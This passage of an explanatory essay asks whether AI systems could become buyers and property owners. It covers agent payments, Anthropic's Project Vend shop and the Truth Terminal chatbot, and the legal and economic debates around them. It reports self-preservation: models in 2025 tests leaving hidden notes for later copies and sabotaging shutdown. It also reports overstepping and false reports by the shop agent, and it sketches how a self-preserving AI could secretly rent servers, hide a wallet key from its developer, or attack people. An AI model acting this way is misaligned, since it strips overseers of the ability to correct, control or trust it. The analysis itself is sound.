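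In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million in payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two sources, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers cut the total by about half. Even real trade may come from ordinary software rather than AI agents, because a script that buys a weather forecast every hour leaves the same payment record as an agent that decides it needs one.

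Hodge then used two tests to estimate agents' share of the remaining $25.6 million. The loose test counted a buyer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required the buyer to do this for months and either appear in a public register of agents or buy from more than one seller. By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the money, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge admits that these estimates may be too low, since an agent that always buys the same thing at the same price would fail both tests. He puts agents' recent spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

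Some published figures are much larger. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment in August that used the same kind of signature as x402, and found that nearly nine-tenths of the money went through a single contract that people use to move funds between blockchains. On Base, one wallet made 13.2 million purchases of less than a cent each from one seller over 52 days, or about three a second. An AI system may or may not have made them. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* (2026) gives an adjusted total of about $15 million since x402 began, close to the most that Ling and colleagues think could be independent.

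These analyses cover only payments on public blockchains. Google, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have helped create other standards for agents' purchases, and an agent can also use a company credit card. Such spending could be much larger than x402 payments, but the money would still belong to a firm.

### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Even if people keep all the money, agents could change what firms produce. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare instructing an agent to writing a contract, because nobody can list in advance what they want in every situation. When an agent fills a gap wrongly, its user gets a worse purchase. These mistakes may also affect prices, depending on whether different agents make the same ones.

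Suppose 1,000 households send agents to buy dinner. Half want rice and half want pasta, and each agent has a 10% chance of buying the wrong one. About 50 households that wanted rice get pasta, and about 50 that wanted pasta get rice. These households are annoyed, but the shops still sell about 500 portions of each, so prices and the shops' orders to suppliers don't change.

A small bias that all agents share can distort a market more than a larger number of random mistakes. Suppose the agents make mistakes only in favour of pasta, perhaps because pasta makers write product descriptions that are easier for the agents to read. The 50 households that wanted rice still get pasta, but everyone who wanted pasta gets it. This halves the number of wrong dinners, but the shops sell 550 portions of pasta and 450 of rice. If pasta makers can't easily increase production at short notice, the price of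 pasta rises, even for people who do their own shopping. Over time, firms will also put more effort into new kinds of pasta, as they did for richer households' groceries in Jaravel's study.

Hadfield and Koh give two conditions under which agents' mistakes don't affect prices. Each buyer must be too small to affect the price, and the mistakes must be independent of one another and average out to zero. Random mistakes can fail the second condition even when the agents have no bias, because they make the less popular product look more popular than it is. If 800 households want pasta and 200 want rice, a 10% chance of error moves 80 households from pasta to rice and only 20 the other way, so the shops sell 740 portions of pasta instead of 800.

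Agents seem likely to share biases, because many of them run on the same few language models. Hadfield and Koh mention agents that favour certain marketplaces, and outsiders who manipulate agents' choices. A seller who discovers a phrase that makes one popular model recommend a product could influence millions of purchases at once, more reliably than any advertisement aimed at people.

Agents could also make markets work better. They can compare many more shops than a person has time for, which should force sellers to compete harder. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' distorted choices lower prices enough to leave buyers better off overall. But searching more widely doesn't always make up for misunderstanding what someone wants. Hadfield and Koh also cite a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for a partner on people's behalf among an unlimited number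 of other clones. When enough different qualities matter in a match, people in the model do better by meeting just two candidates in person.

Production could drift from what people want in this way even without the third step of the argument, in which money passes to AI systems. The household has paid for its pasta, so to the pasta maker it looks like a satisfied customer. How far production could drift depends on how much of the shopping agents do, and at one order in 635,000 they do too little to affect prices.

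### Selling to software

Some sellers have nevertheless started designing for agents. Hodge explains that a seller who wants agents as customers needs a page that software can read, a price for each request, and an address that an agent can find without a person looking at the site.

Coinbase runs a catalogue where sellers can list services like this. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues found that it had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but these directed payment to only 811 different recipients. Two automated listing generators produced 77% of the catalogue and earned about $2,234 from it in total. Of the 811 recipients, 624 had received at least one payment, and 249 had earned $10 or more. When they contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, only about half still responded with a proper request for payment.

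Bitquery found a similar pattern among everyone who received such a payment on Base in August, whether or not they were in the catalogue. The median seller earned $2.50 that month. Of about 80,600 sellers who took a payment in July, fewer than 6% took one in August. But of the roughly 1,300 who took ten or more payments in July, about three-quarters were still trading a month later. So a small group of firms does seem to have regular customers that are programs.

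Larger companies are preparing too. The foundation that now looks after x402 started in July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, according to Grigera Naón. But joining a foundation or putting up a web page costs very little. Micron closed Crucial to serve customers ready to sign for billions of dollars' worth of memory. No company has closed a business to serve customers who spend $2.50 a month, and the first step of the argument gives us no reason to expect one to.

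### Claude's shop

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested what would happen if its language model, Claude, ran a business (*Project Vend*, 2025). Anthropic and the safety-testing company Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. For about a month, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius decided what to stock and what to charge.

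Claudius was instructed at the outset that it owned a vending machine and that its task was to make a profit. It started with a sum of money and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices, and chat with customers on the office messaging system. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also secretly acted as the wholesaler.

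Claudius lost money, and its biggest loss came from tungsten cubes, small, heavy blocks of metal that one employee had requested as a joke. Other employees then wanted them too, and Claudius bought a batch and sold them for less than it had paid. It turned down a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When someone pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

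On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff told it that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then described an invented meeting in which someone explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and after that it went back to normal.

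Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes Claudius as a much better shopkeeper. It now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It could browse suppliers' websites and always see what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

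Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, another copy of the model named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credit doubled, and Cash approved about eight times as many requests for generous treatment as it refused. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. On some nights, the two agents messaged each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of Cash. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so each was poorly placed to catch the other's mistakes. The shopping agents in the pasta example would have the same problem if they all ran on one model.

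Claudius also made mistakes that a human shopkeeper would probably have avoided. It nearly signed a contract to sell onions in January at a fixed price, which a US law from 1958 forbids. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour. That is well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

Claudius had less control over money than an ordinary shop manager, although its instructions called it the owner. Even in the second phase, Anthropic did not give it access to a payment system, so a person had to check every purchase. In practice it was a proxy agent with an unusually broad task. It stocked drinks, T-shirts and tungsten because Anthropic's staff wanted them, and it paid people to fill the fridge because it could not do so itself. An AI system that runs a shop for people will spend most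 of its money on things people want, regardless of who keeps the profit.

### Truth Terminal

The best-known AI system linked to a fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X. Andy Ayrey, an independent researcher, built it from Llama, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on conversations with a modified version of Claude. It often wrote about how ideas spread from person to person. Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes the chatbot's autonomy as limited.

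In July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen talked to the bot on X and offered it a grant. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot asked for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" in case it became less able to earn money. Andreessen agreed and sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

The larger sum came from Goatseus Maximus, a cryptocurrency that somebody created in October 2024 as a joke based on one of the bot's favourite themes. The bot promoted it, and people sent some of the coins to the bot's wallet. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* (Lazar, 2024) dates the bot's first million to 20 October. The Donut (2024) reported that by the end of the month, all the coins in existence were worth more than $550 million at the market price. Both figures are values on paper. A coin like this earns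 nothing, so it is worth only what the next buyer will pay, and selling millions of dollars' worth at once would have pushed the price down.

Truth Terminal did not control the money. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* notes that the bot could produce only text and memes, and could neither create coins nor trade them. It quotes a statement from Ayrey that he managed the wallet, that he would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity, and that he would leave the coins alone until there was an open process for deciding what to do with them. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) adds that Ayrey described the bot as only partly autonomous and often dependent on human judgement. So the "first AI millionaire" was a chatbot whose human creator held a wallet on its behalf. (The next section covers who has legal title to such money.)

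The processor and extra training on the bot's wish list are very close to the chips and upkeep in the fourth step of the argument. Andreessen has also said that the bot was obsessed with forests and wanted to buy a server farm in a secluded one. But according to a retelling in Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin*, it first responded to the grant by asking about a luxury yacht. When Ayrey explained that $50,000 would not buy one, it asked about cheaper ones.

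A language model learns from human writing, which includes many stories about computers that want independence and people who get rich and buy boats. Truth Terminal may have been continuing such stories, so its requests are weak evidence that it wanted anything. But a seller might not care. If the bot had been able to spend the money, a hardware shop would have sold it the processor without asking whether it really wanted one, and the sale would have had the same effect on prices either way.

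### What AI systems would want to buy

Suppose an agent has a $10 allowance to write a market report and finishes it after spending $3 on data and $1 on help from a stronger model. If the other $6 goes back to the firm or stays in the wallet until the next job, the agent bought things only because the task required them. If it spends the $6 on something unrelated to any task, such as an extra month of server time for itself, it may have wants of its own. Only this unrelated spending would be final demand by an AI owner.

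The demand in all the Chainalysis categories looks like derived demand, because an agent needs models, data, search and code checks to do a job for someone.

The distinction is harder to draw when a task has no natural end. Hadfield and Koh mention that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed challenging AI agents to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent with a goal like that has reason to buy more computing power as long as it brings in more than it costs, and if nobody takes the profits out, it could keep buying indefinitely. It would then behave much like an AI that owned its money and wanted chips for their own sake, although a person had set the goal and the agent was buying them only to finish the job. Anthropic warned in its first report on the shop that more capable systems "may have reason to acquire resources without human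 oversight".

It is an open question whether language models also have wants that do not come from a task. Research so far has addressed the narrower question of whether their choices are consistent. In the standard test, economists offer someone a guaranteed $40 or a coin toss for $100, then change the amounts and the odds many times. If the person always chooses as though they had scored each outcome and picked the option with the highest average score, economists say they maximise expected utility. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea would fail, because no set of scores fits those choices.

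Hadfield and Koh cite five studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models' behavior fit this standard. The models' choices about risk, time and other matters were consistent enough to be described as preferences. When the models departed from the standard, they sometimes made the same mistakes people do.

A 2025 paper by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, which Hadfield and Koh also cite, challenges the idea that models have stable preferences that people can reliably steer. If rewording a question changes a model's answer, for instance, it is hard to tell which answer reflects its preferences. In other tests, GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, did only 33% better than guessing at economic reasoning in strategic situations. This result matters less now because it measured ability, and models have improved greatly since.

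Better reasoning would probably make models' choices more consistent, but consistency alone would not settle the matter. Hadfield and Koh point out that the models were trained on economics textbooks. A model could pass the test because it has learned how a rational person would answer, and still choose differently when spending real money. How a system spends real money over a long period, without being told what to buy, would be stronger evidence, but experiments so far have not tested this.

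A little extra training can also change a model's behaviour a great deal. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to put security flaws into code. When a user then mentioned trouble with their spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin, which it had not done before the training and which nobody had taught it to do. An AI owner's goals might arise similarly, as a side effect of training its developers did for another reason.

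Claudius may be a mild example, perhaps the clearest in these cases, of an AI system spending money on an end that its owner had not set. Its instructions were to make a profit, but it kept spending the shop's money on discounts and free tungsten for people who asked nicely. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its bad deals because its training to be helpful made it act more like a friend than a shopkeeper. An AI system with the same habits and its own money might well give that money away to people.

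AI systems might also spend money on preserving themselves. Hadfield and Koh cite safety tests from 2025 in which Claude, expecting to lose its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, and in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism that would have switched it off. Researchers designed these situations to see what the models would do, so the results may not show how the models behave in ordinary use. But a system that tried to keep itself running and also controlled money could rent a server from a company that knew nothing about its developer, pay the electricity bill a year in advance, and store a spare copy somewhere else.

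## Whether an AI system may own property and make contracts

If an AI system pays a year in advance to rent a server and the hosting company switches the server off after a week, the AI system can't sue, because courts hear claims only from people and from bodies that the law treats as persons, such as companies. An AI system that knows the password to an account can spend the money in it, but doesn't own that money.

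### What ownership adds to a password

A developer that empties a wallet its AI system has been using has only moved its own money, whereas an employer that empties a worker's bank account has committed theft. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that anyone who makes a deal with an AI system today can break it without penalty. The system's owner can also take whatever the system earns, or promise it a share and then break the promise.

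Ownership also makes borrowing possible. A lender wants a borrower it can sue and property it can seize. An AI owner with $2 million could borrow $8 million to buy a $10 million solar farm and repay the loan by selling power, rather than having to save the whole price first.

Property owners can also refuse offers, as when a family turns down a developer who wants to buy its house. An AI system that belongs to a company can't refuse work for long, because the company can retrain or delete it.

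An AI system might get some of these powers without the law's help. Nobody can easily take cryptocurrency from a wallet without its key, so a system that kept the key secret even from its developer would control the money in practice. That would be enough to buy data at two cents a time, but not to buy land or a power station or to sign a ten-year supply contract, because those buyers rely on public registers and courts. The law therefore greatly influences how important AI owners could become as customers.

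### Whose contract it is

When a proxy agent places an order, the contract binds the person or firm using the agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. The parties are still the people or firms, who use the programs as tools. *How to Count AIs* quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who says the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI systems create benefits or cause injuries.

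In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, the coins associated with the chatbot Truth Terminal belong to its creator, Andy Ayrey, or to any trust he transfers them to, and not to Truth Terminal itself.

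The rule is harder to apply when the instructions are vague. Hadfield and Koh note that under ordinary agency law, a principal is responsible only for what its agent had actual or apparent authority to do. Courts also rarely hold people liable for things they could not have foreseen. If a shopkeeper tells an agent to "make $1 million" and it leases a warehouse in Rotterdam, it is unclear whether the shopkeeper authorised the lease.

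Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to assign liability for what AI agents do. The law could require every agent to be registered to a person or firm that answers for everything it does. Or it could make the agent a legal person, with its own assets that a court could seize to pay its victims. The second option would give AI systems property even if nobody thought they deserved it, because people who suffer losses need someone with money to sue.

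### A company without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued for more than a decade that software can already get most of these powers through a limited liability company (LLC), a type of American company whose owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement. Delaware requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be human, as *How to Count AIs* notes, but an LLC doesn't need a board of directors.

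Bayern's route has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers property to the company, such as cash and the computers that run the software.
4. The person withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

Suppose an LLC run by software owns forty vending machines. The software orders the drinks, pays a mechanic and decides when to buy another machine. Legally, the company owns the machines and the takings, and the software owns nothing. But the software controls all the money, and no person has a claim to the profits. Bayern (2019) says in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that LLC laws can give software "the basic capabilities of legal personhood" in this way.

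Such a company would come close to being an AI that owns property, although its founder might still have set its goals. If the operating agreement requires the software to sell drinks as cheaply as possible, the company is carrying out a person's wishes, much as a charitable foundation does after its founder dies. But no person's wishes determine how the company spends its money if the agreement lets the software choose its own goals.

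The fourth step is the most doubtful. Under the model statute that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override, but a judge might disagree. The founder could also try forming two companies, each the only member of the other, so that neither ever lacks a member.

In a 2019 essay, Bayern rejects three objections from critics who expect courts to block such companies. Some think the idea is too far outside our legal experience, some think judges will fear a robot takeover, and others say that law exists to promote human rights. The third objection seems weak, since courts enforce companies' contracts every day. The first is stronger, because legislators who let an LLC survive for a time without members were probably thinking of a founder's death, and a judge could refuse to extend the rule to software.

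Banks could be a more immediate obstacle, because they have to establish who their customers are before opening an account. A company with no people behind it might struggle to open one, though it could still hold cryptocurrency.

Few people are likely to put much money into such a company, because they would never get it back. The company could still grow, since it would never have to pay a dividend. If it grew 10% a year, $100,000 would become about $12 million in fifty years, which is large for a vending business but tiny compared with the American economy.

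### Companies whose controllers nobody can see

*Algorithmic Entities* (2018), by the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, takes Bayern's idea seriously and warns that software could use companies to hide what it is while it trades, accumulates wealth and does harm. Algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of American LLCs and of most types of company in most countries. Closing a loophole in one state would therefore achieve little, because the company could move to another state or country. Governments also compete to attract companies, which gives them a reason to keep their rules loose.

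LoPucki adds that governments, especially in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to change this in 2021 by requiring most companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement. Suppliers would also have trouble telling who controls a company, because a wholesaler that sold drinks to the vending company, for example, would see an ordinary business that paid its bills.

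LoPucki also expects these powers to be very hard to take back. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) quotes his view that revoking them would require amending thousands of laws on companies and similar entities.

Most people who want software to run a business do not need a memberless company. They can own the business and collect the profits while the software makes the decisions, which is much more attractive to the founder. LoPucki's warning about hidden control applies to both arrangements, but only the memberless company takes purchasing power away from people.

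### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's law, from 2022, says that AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" shall not be granted personhood. In 2023 North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person. A Utah law from 2024 forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. The law also covers bodies of water, plants, the weather and astronomical objects, so legislators seem to have been thinking at least as much about campaigns for the rights of nature as about AI.

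These laws may not stop Bayern's vending company, because the legal person is the LLC. Ohio's House Bill 469, as Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced it in 2025, went further. It would have declared AI systems nonsentient, barred them from owning or controlling property, and kept them from serving as directors or managers of companies. That rule would cover the vending company, but it might also cover ordinary firms that let software manage their accounts.

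In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", which could be liable for damage they caused. The resolution had no legal force, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

A ban on AI ownership would rule out one part of the argument about purchasing power, because AI systems could not legally keep what they earned. It would not help a claims handler who lost a job to software. The money that used to pay the handler's wages would go to the software's human owners, who might be few and very rich.

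### The case for giving AI systems rights

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think such bans would make people less safe. They propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs such as deliberate damage. They have in mind future systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan ahead, and have goals that differ from ours. Their safety argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems can feel anything.

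Salib and Goldstein start with the incentives under present law. If an AI system's goals overlap 40% with its owner's, the owner would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist, since it can't pursue its goals after being deleted. They model the conflict as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. An attack by people includes shutting the system down or retraining it, while an attack by the AI system is anything that permanently stops people from interfering.

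| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an aggressive one. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

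Threatening the AI system with punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has little to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. In their model, people would have to let an obedient system keep more than 1,000, or it would rebel. They would also have to keep more than 3,000 for themselves, or they would do better to leave the system alone. They can do both if a successful attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth only 3,999, because the two amounts add up to more than 4,000.

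The two sides can't simply sign a peace treaty either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left in which the other could sue.

### Why trade could make peace pay

Courts can enforce small contracts, though. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, then make a similar deal the next day. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. If both sides expect to keep trading for long enough, each does better by not attacking.

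Salib and Goldstein leave out the fact that people usually value future gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300, far less than attacking. With these payoffs, trade is worth more than attacking only if the drop from one trade to the next is less than 0.06%. The drop may be that small, since they imagine billions of contracts with very little time between them. But peace then depends on frequent trade and on both sides caring about the distant future.

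Even then, peace is not the only stable outcome, because if either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant these rights before AI systems become dangerous. People would then give up some of what the systems produced, when they could have kept it all, and this sacrifice would make their promise of peace more believable.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but both sides in each case were human and needed roughly the same things to live. Neither side could quickly copy itself or expect to become far more capable within a few years.

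### What people would have left to sell

The trade also has to remain worthwhile for the AI systems. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to eventually become better than people at every valuable task, but they think people could still find work through comparative advantage. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300, because she would lose $500 in fees by doing it herself.

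An AI system might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Any computing time it spends controlling a repair robot is time it can't spend on primes. If it is short of chips, it may prefer to pay a person to fix its servers, because a person doesn't need AI chips.

The result could be very different if the AI system is short of energy. Suppose a robot uses 5 kilowatt-hours to do a day's repairs, while a human technician needs 20 kilowatt-hours a day for food, heating and travel. Hiring the technician would then use four times as much energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal fails in this case, and that the AI system would have an incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

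They hope that more capable AI will solve this problem by inventing better energy sources, such as fusion reactors. It might, but in 2026 data centres are short of both memory chips and electricity, and the electricity shortage is the one that would make trade fail. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage, just as it didn't guarantee that farm horses' work would be worth the cost of feeding them.

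If the trade lasts, Salib and Goldstein expect people to gain a great deal. AI systems could offer new medicines and scientific discoveries in exchange. People who maintained valuable chips could earn high wages, and people would still hire one another for work that was too expensive to give to AI systems.

Salib and Goldstein also think property would make AI systems easier to govern. A court can fine a system that owns something, or ban it from a market. Governments could then require AI systems to disclose how they use their computers, and forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, or to make themselves more capable without human oversight. They would deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely, and any general right to privacy, because both could upset the balance of power.

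### Whether these rights would create the customers people fear

Letting AI systems own property could avert a war between humans and AI systems, yet still bring about the slower loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. An AI system that sold a vaccine design for $50 million would own that money and might well spend it on chips and electricity. Firms would then have a rich new customer that didn't need food or housing.

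Salib and Goldstein worry about AI wealth mainly because it could buy the means to attack people. They say much less about how ordinary prices would change if AI systems outbid people for land and power without ever attacking anyone.

Their argument suggests a partial reply. An AI system needs computers, and people own them. If it spends the $50 million on renting servers from a human-owned company, the money becomes human income again. The company's owners can spend it as they like, and people also have the vaccine. People as a whole lose purchasing power only to the extent that the AI system keeps its money or buys things that earn more, such as its own servers.

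Ownership of productive property matters more than the right to make contracts. A government could let AI systems earn and spend money but forbid them to own farmland or power stations, much as many American states restrict foreign ownership of farmland. That would protect people's hold on scarce resources, but it would leave the AI systems with less to lose in a conflict.

*How to Count AIs*, by Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel, may offer a better reply. It proposes "algorithmic corporations" that AI systems run and people own. Each would have a digital certificate, which an AI system would have to present to sign a contract or spend the corporation's money. A public register would show who owned the corporation and what each AI system was authorized to do, which would also address LoPucki's worry about hidden controllers.

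If the owners can take out the profits, purchasing power stays with people. But Salib and Goldstein's case for peace requires AI systems to have something of their own to lose, and the more freely the owners can withdraw the money, the less reason the AI systems have to protect the arrangement. If the owners can't withdraw it, the AI systems effectively own it, and people no longer hold that purchasing power.

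Taxes on AI systems' wealth could return some of it to people. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems could trust governments not to tax away everything they earned, because very heavy taxes would destroy the gains from trade. They point out that foreign companies, like AI systems, can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that they become worthless. The same restraint would limit how much people could recover through taxes.

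Salib and Goldstein doubt that granting rights too early would be a serious mistake, because they expect that people would unite and take the rights away if AI systems tried to seize power and failed. But if people lost purchasing power gradually, there might never be an event that united them. Rents might rise a little faster than wages each year, while the firms that sold to AI systems became richer and lobbied to keep their customers. LoPucki's worry that the rights would be difficult to revoke seems more realistic in that case.

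### Whose welfare counts

In the argument about purchasing power, whatever AI systems consume counts as a loss to people. But if some AI systems have interests of their own, the electricity they use might do some good, as it does when it heats a flat.

Economists often defend markets with the first welfare theorem. According to the theorem, under certain conditions a competitive market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The conditions include that no buyer or seller can influence prices and that all important side effects are priced.

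Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that the theorem also assumes we already know who counts as "somebody". Economists have usually taken it for granted that people count and machines are tools. Perrier restates the theorem so that this has to be decided before any trading begins. Each AI system gets one of four labels: tool, delegate, agent or welfare subject. If $\sigma(i)$ is the label of system $i$, those whose welfare counts are

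$$B(\sigma)=\{\,i : i \text{ is human, or } \sigma(i)\in\{\text{agent},\ \text{welfare subject}\}\,\}$$

A delegate, such as an AI that shops for a user, acts for someone else, so only its principal's welfare counts. An agent counts because it makes its own economic decisions, and a welfare subject counts because it can, for example, feel pleasure or pain. Perrier doesn't claim that any current AI system is an agent or a welfare subject in these senses. He stresses that a system can be a very capable strategist without its welfare counting.

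The same purchase at the same price can be efficient or inefficient, depending on whose welfare counts. Suppose an AI system that owns property buys ten megawatt-hours of electricity to look for prime numbers, while a family next door is cold. If only people count, giving the electricity to the family helps someone and hurts nobody, so the original outcome was inefficient. If the AI system counts too, the transfer makes it worse off, and the original outcome may have been efficient.

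An efficient economy can still be unfair, however. An economy in which AI systems own almost everything and people go hungry could be Pareto efficient, because feeding the people would mean taking something from the AI systems. The same is true of a human economy in which one person owns all the food. Even if AI systems have interests, it doesn't follow that they should get whatever they can pay for.

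Legal personhood doesn't determine whether a being matters morally. A company is a legal person though it feels nothing, and a horse can suffer but is not a legal person in any American state. Salib and Goldstein note that philosophers disagree about whether a being's welfare matters because it is conscious, can feel pleasure and pain, or has goals. An AI system with the goal of finding prime numbers might meet only the last of these criteria.

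Salib and Goldstein give another reason to let AI systems own property. People may not know what is good for an AI system, but one with money could choose for itself. However, it could use money to pursue its goals whether or not it had any welfare, so we couldn't tell from its spending whether it deserved a share.

Copying would make the question harder still. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical copy of Claude that makes seventeen more copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. If each copy's interests counted as much as a person's, anyone with enough servers could make enough copies within hours to outweigh the interests of a whole town.

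## Whether an economy could run without human buyers

### Do firms need human customers?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could bring annual economic growth of 5% to 10% along with unemployment of 10% to 20%. The head of the Predistribution Initiative, a nonprofit that works with investors to reduce inequality, did not think both could happen at once. ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* asks where demand would come from if so many people had no work.

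Some people are reassured by the thought that if firms can't do without human customers, they would eventually want governments to give people money, if only so that the firms could stay in business.

In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, the pseudonymous writer cousin_it (2026) calls the belief that an economy needs human buyers a fallacy. Sellers want something in return for their goods, so a customer with nothing to offer is useless to them. A baker who gives someone $5 to buy a $5 loaf ends up with the same $5 and one loaf fewer. AI companies can offer each other something in return. One that runs a power station can trade electricity for chips with one that makes them, and no person has to buy anything.

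There is an exception when machines stand idle because their owners want to save more than anyone wants to invest (see "What job loss would do to human spending"). Extra spending then raises output, and handing out money could pay for itself. But although firms need buyers, the buyers don't have to be people. An order for a new power station would put the machines back to work just as well as an order for groceries.

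### Steel and mining robots

*Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post by Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. Then an investment fund run by software buys the company. Finally, the company switches from selling batteries for family cars to selling them for trucks that carry raw materials between factories. It still has customers, and its sales may be growing, but no person wants anything it makes.

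Alexander reduces an economy without human buyers to two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses those robots to produce steel. Each buys everything the other makes.

Economists have had a model of this kind of economy since the 1930s, when the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast it could grow. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes the economy as a list of processes, each of which turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others. The system is closed, so every good has to be made from other goods in it.

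Suppose Alexander's companies start a year with 10 robots and 100 tonnes of steel. The robots mine and smelt 120 tonnes of new steel and then wear out. Meanwhile, an automatic factory turns the original 100 tonnes into 12 new robots. The next year starts with 12 robots and 120 tonnes of steel. If the companies put everything back into production, output grows by 20% a year, and after twenty years it is 38 times as large.

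If people took a tenth of the steel and robots each year for their own use, growth would fall from 20% to 8%. If they took a sixth, it would stop. An economy that serves nobody can therefore grow faster than one that serves people. Von Neumann's own model included workers, but they consumed only what they needed to keep working.

A closed machine economy, in which machines and the firms that run them buy all the output, is thus possible in theory. The example makes it look easier than it would be, because it assumes unlimited ore and needs only two goods. According to *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model*, the maximum growth rate should fall as an economy has to produce more kinds of goods, and rise as it has more technologies to choose from. Real robots need motors, lubricants, chips and thousands of other things, and people still make or repair many of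 them.

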